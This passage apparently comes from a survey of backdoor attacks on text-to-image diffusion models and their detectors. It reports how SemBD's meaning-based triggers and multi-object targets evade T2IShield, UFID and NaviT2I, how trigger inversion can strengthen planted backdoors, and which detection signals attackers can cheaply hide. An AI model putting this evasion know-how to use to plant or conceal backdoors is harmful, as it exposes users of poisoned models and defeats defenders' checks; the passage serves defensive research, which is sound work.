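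Developers can still make their tests more informative by reporting detection rate, ASR and FID for every attempt, including the failures, and stating how much computing time the attacker had. A curve of detection rate against ASR and FID is more useful to an operator than a statement that the attack failed, because it shows how much attack success and image quality a patient attacker would have to give up to avoid detection. Testing by another group would also help, since that group would have a stronger incentive to make the attack succeed.

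### Triggers defined by meaning

SemBD, the attack in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, is the prompt-side counterpart of DisDet's trigger. It responds to a described scene, however the user words it, which is meant to evade detectors that look for one influential word. Its target is a different scene with several objects, a choice aimed at detectors that look for similar attention maps. In one tested pair, a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard becomes an astronaut riding a horse on Mars.

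On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SemBD produced the target for all 100 test prompts. GPT-5 wrote these prompts, and none were used to plant the backdoor. FID on clean prompts was 23.8, compared with 24.5 for the unmodified model. The next table gives each detector's accuracy on equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, where guessing scores 50%.

| Attack | NaviT2I | T2IShield, threshold on F | T2IShield, covariance classifier | UFID |
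|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 98.2% | 75.0% | 78.9% | 87.4% |
| Personalisation | 92.8% | 45.8% | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| BadT2I | 90.8% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 54.9% |
| Rickrolling | 88.3% | 47.0% | 64.5% | 54.6% |
| EvilEdit | 54.3% | 55.5% | 54.0% | 45.5% |
| SemBD | 52.5% | 57.0% | 48.5% | 39.5% |

NaviT2I scored 88% or more on four of the older attacks but fell to chance on SemBD, where it flagged 12.0% of triggered prompts and 9.8% of prompts on a clean model. UFID flagged 20.1% of triggered prompts and 18.7% on the clean model. The covariance classifier flagged fewer triggered prompts (2.0%) than prompts on the clean model (5.4%). Only the threshold on F did somewhat better than chance, flagging 25.8% of triggered prompts and 11.4% on the clean model. Its detection rate ranged from 12% to 36% in six repeats with different random seeds.

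T2IShield and UFID also did badly on most of the older attacks, which makes their results on SemBD less informative. The threshold on F caught 83.7% of Rickrolling's triggered prompts, so an accuracy of 47.0% implies that it also flagged about 90% of the clean ones. The T2IShield paper reported far fewer false alarms on the same attack. The threshold probably didn't suit these models, and recalibrating it might improve the results in every row.

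In a further test with a single object as SemBD's target, T2IShield caught 100% of triggered prompts with the threshold on F and 98% with the covariance classifier, and its accuracy rose to 80.4% and 88.0% respectively. SemBD therefore evades attention-based detection mostly because its usual target contains several objects, and an attacker who wants one particular object to appear can't hide this way. NaviT2I's accuracy improved much less, to 60.2%, which suggests that it fails because the trigger is based on meaning.

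### What the meaning-based trigger costs the attacker

When a trigger works with many wordings, some unintended prompts also set it off. The researchers removed or changed parts of the scene and counted how often the target still appeared.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Without the subject | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Without the action | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Without the object | 3.0% | 0% |
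| Without the setting | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Similar scene, such as a dog instead of a cat | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Two elements missing | 0% | 2.0% |
| Unrelated prompt | 0% | 0% |

Training the model to ignore partial scenes reduces accidental activations, but pushing this too far could also lower the attack success rate, to 73% in one SDXL setting. The remaining activations are a risk for the attacker because, if the scene is common, users who don't know about the backdoor will sometimes get an astronaut when they ask for a cat, and some will complain. An attacker can avoid this by choosing a rare scene.

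SemBD also doesn't hide the mismatch between prompt and picture. The CLIP score between the target's description and a clean model's picture of the trigger scene was 9.6, while ordinary prompts and their pictures score about 26. A triggered picture would therefore probably score around 10 against the prompt the user typed. A defender could check this with one CLIP comparison per picture and no access to the weights. The paper didn't test SemBD against BlackMirror or any other detector that compares the picture with the prompt, though its conclusion recommends this kind of defence for future work.

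Repairs that don't use the trigger had little success. After fine-tuning on clean captioned drawings, the attack success rate stayed above 90%. Pruning 30% of the network left it at 97%, and pruning half brought it to zero but raised FID from 23.8 to 47.5. A defender who has caught a few triggered prompts has a better chance, because *Backdoor Sentinel*'s repair starts from a whole prompt and doesn't need to know which words activate the backdoor. The repair would have to generalise to paraphrases, and the existing experiments don't show whether it does.

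### IBA and the attention-based detectors

IBA, which uses a sentence structure as its trigger, was an earlier attempt to defeat T2IShield and UFID. It disguises the model's attention, and changes to the text easily break its trigger, whereas UFID relies on the trigger surviving such changes. Zhang and colleagues, who designed IBA, reported that it had an ASR of 97.5% and that, on average, over 98% of triggered prompts passed three detectors.

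The SemBD experiments confirm that IBA evades T2IShield, but not its other reported results. T2IShield caught only 4.0% of IBA's triggered prompts with the threshold on F and 0.2% with the covariance classifier. But the ASR was 66.2%. On clean prompts, FID was 48.7, about twice the clean model's, and the CLIP score fell from 26.4 to 15.9. The backdoored model therefore follows ordinary prompts too poorly to meet the third condition. The SemBD paper attributes the damage to the altered text encoder. However, the paper promotes a rival attack and may not have reproduced IBA well.

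NaviT2I's 83% detection rate on IBA's triggered prompts in the same tables is misleading. Its accuracy was 49.5%, so it must also have flagged about 84% of the clean prompts. DAA and SET, however, both separated IBA's triggered prompts from clean ones well in their developers' own tests.

### Using inversion to strengthen a trigger

Trigger inversion can also help an attacker. In the 2025 extension of PureDiffusion, Truong and Le use their search to strengthen a trigger the attacker has already planted. A backdoored network usually responds to a range of patterns around the one it was trained on, and the planted pattern is rarely the most effective of them. The search finds a pattern that shifts the network's predictions more consistently from step to step. Truong and Le report that this raises the ASR of existing attacks to nearly 100% and makes backdoor training up to 20 times faster, because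 a stronger trigger works even when the network has only partly learned the backdoor.

The ASR measured with the attacker's original trigger can understate what the backdoor can do, as it did in one of the earlier PureDiffusion tests. After a repair, the defender should therefore measure the ASR with the strongest pattern a new search can find. Shorter backdoor training might make detection harder, since Elijah and TERD struggled to recover triggers when the attacker poisoned less of the data.

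Publishing inversion methods probably gives the original attacker only a modest advantage. The hard part for a defender is searching without knowing the target, but the attacker already knows the target and can optimise towards it directly. The larger risk is that a third party downloads a public model, recovers a working trigger that somebody else planted, and uses it against services built on that model. Services that draw their own starting noise are protected from this.

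### Which signals are costly to hide

| Signal | What hiding it costs the attacker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram of the starting noise | Almost nothing | DisDet's evading trigger kept a high ASR and a good FID |
| Resemblance between attention maps | Little, if the target can contain several objects | T2IShield caught 2% to 26% of SemBD's triggered prompts, but at least 98% with a single-object target |
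| One word with an unusually large effect | Some accidental activations by ordinary users | NaviT2I's accuracy on SemBD was 52.5% |
| Agreement among pictures | Little | UFID was at or below chance on SemBD and on several attacks that make no effort to hide |
| Trigger in the predicted noise at the first step | Unclear with an ordinary sampler, and little if the attacker controls the sampler | An and colleagues' two attempts failed, but TrojDiff avoids the signal by design |
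| Distance between triggered and clean noise | Damage to ordinary pictures | Mo and colleagues' scaled-down triggers |
| Mismatch between prompt and picture | A less useful target | Follows from the attacker's aim, with no adaptive test yet |

Some signals are hard for an attacker to remove because the attack depends on them. A noise trigger has to differ enough from ordinary noise for the network to distinguish the two, and a prompt backdoor has to draw something the user didn't ask for. Other signals, such as a histogram or the shape of an attention map, are side effects that the attacker can train away. Even so, the mismatch between prompt and image shrinks when the target is close to the request, as with a rival brand's version of the same product, and BlackMirror had trouble distinguishing a bicycle from a motorbike.
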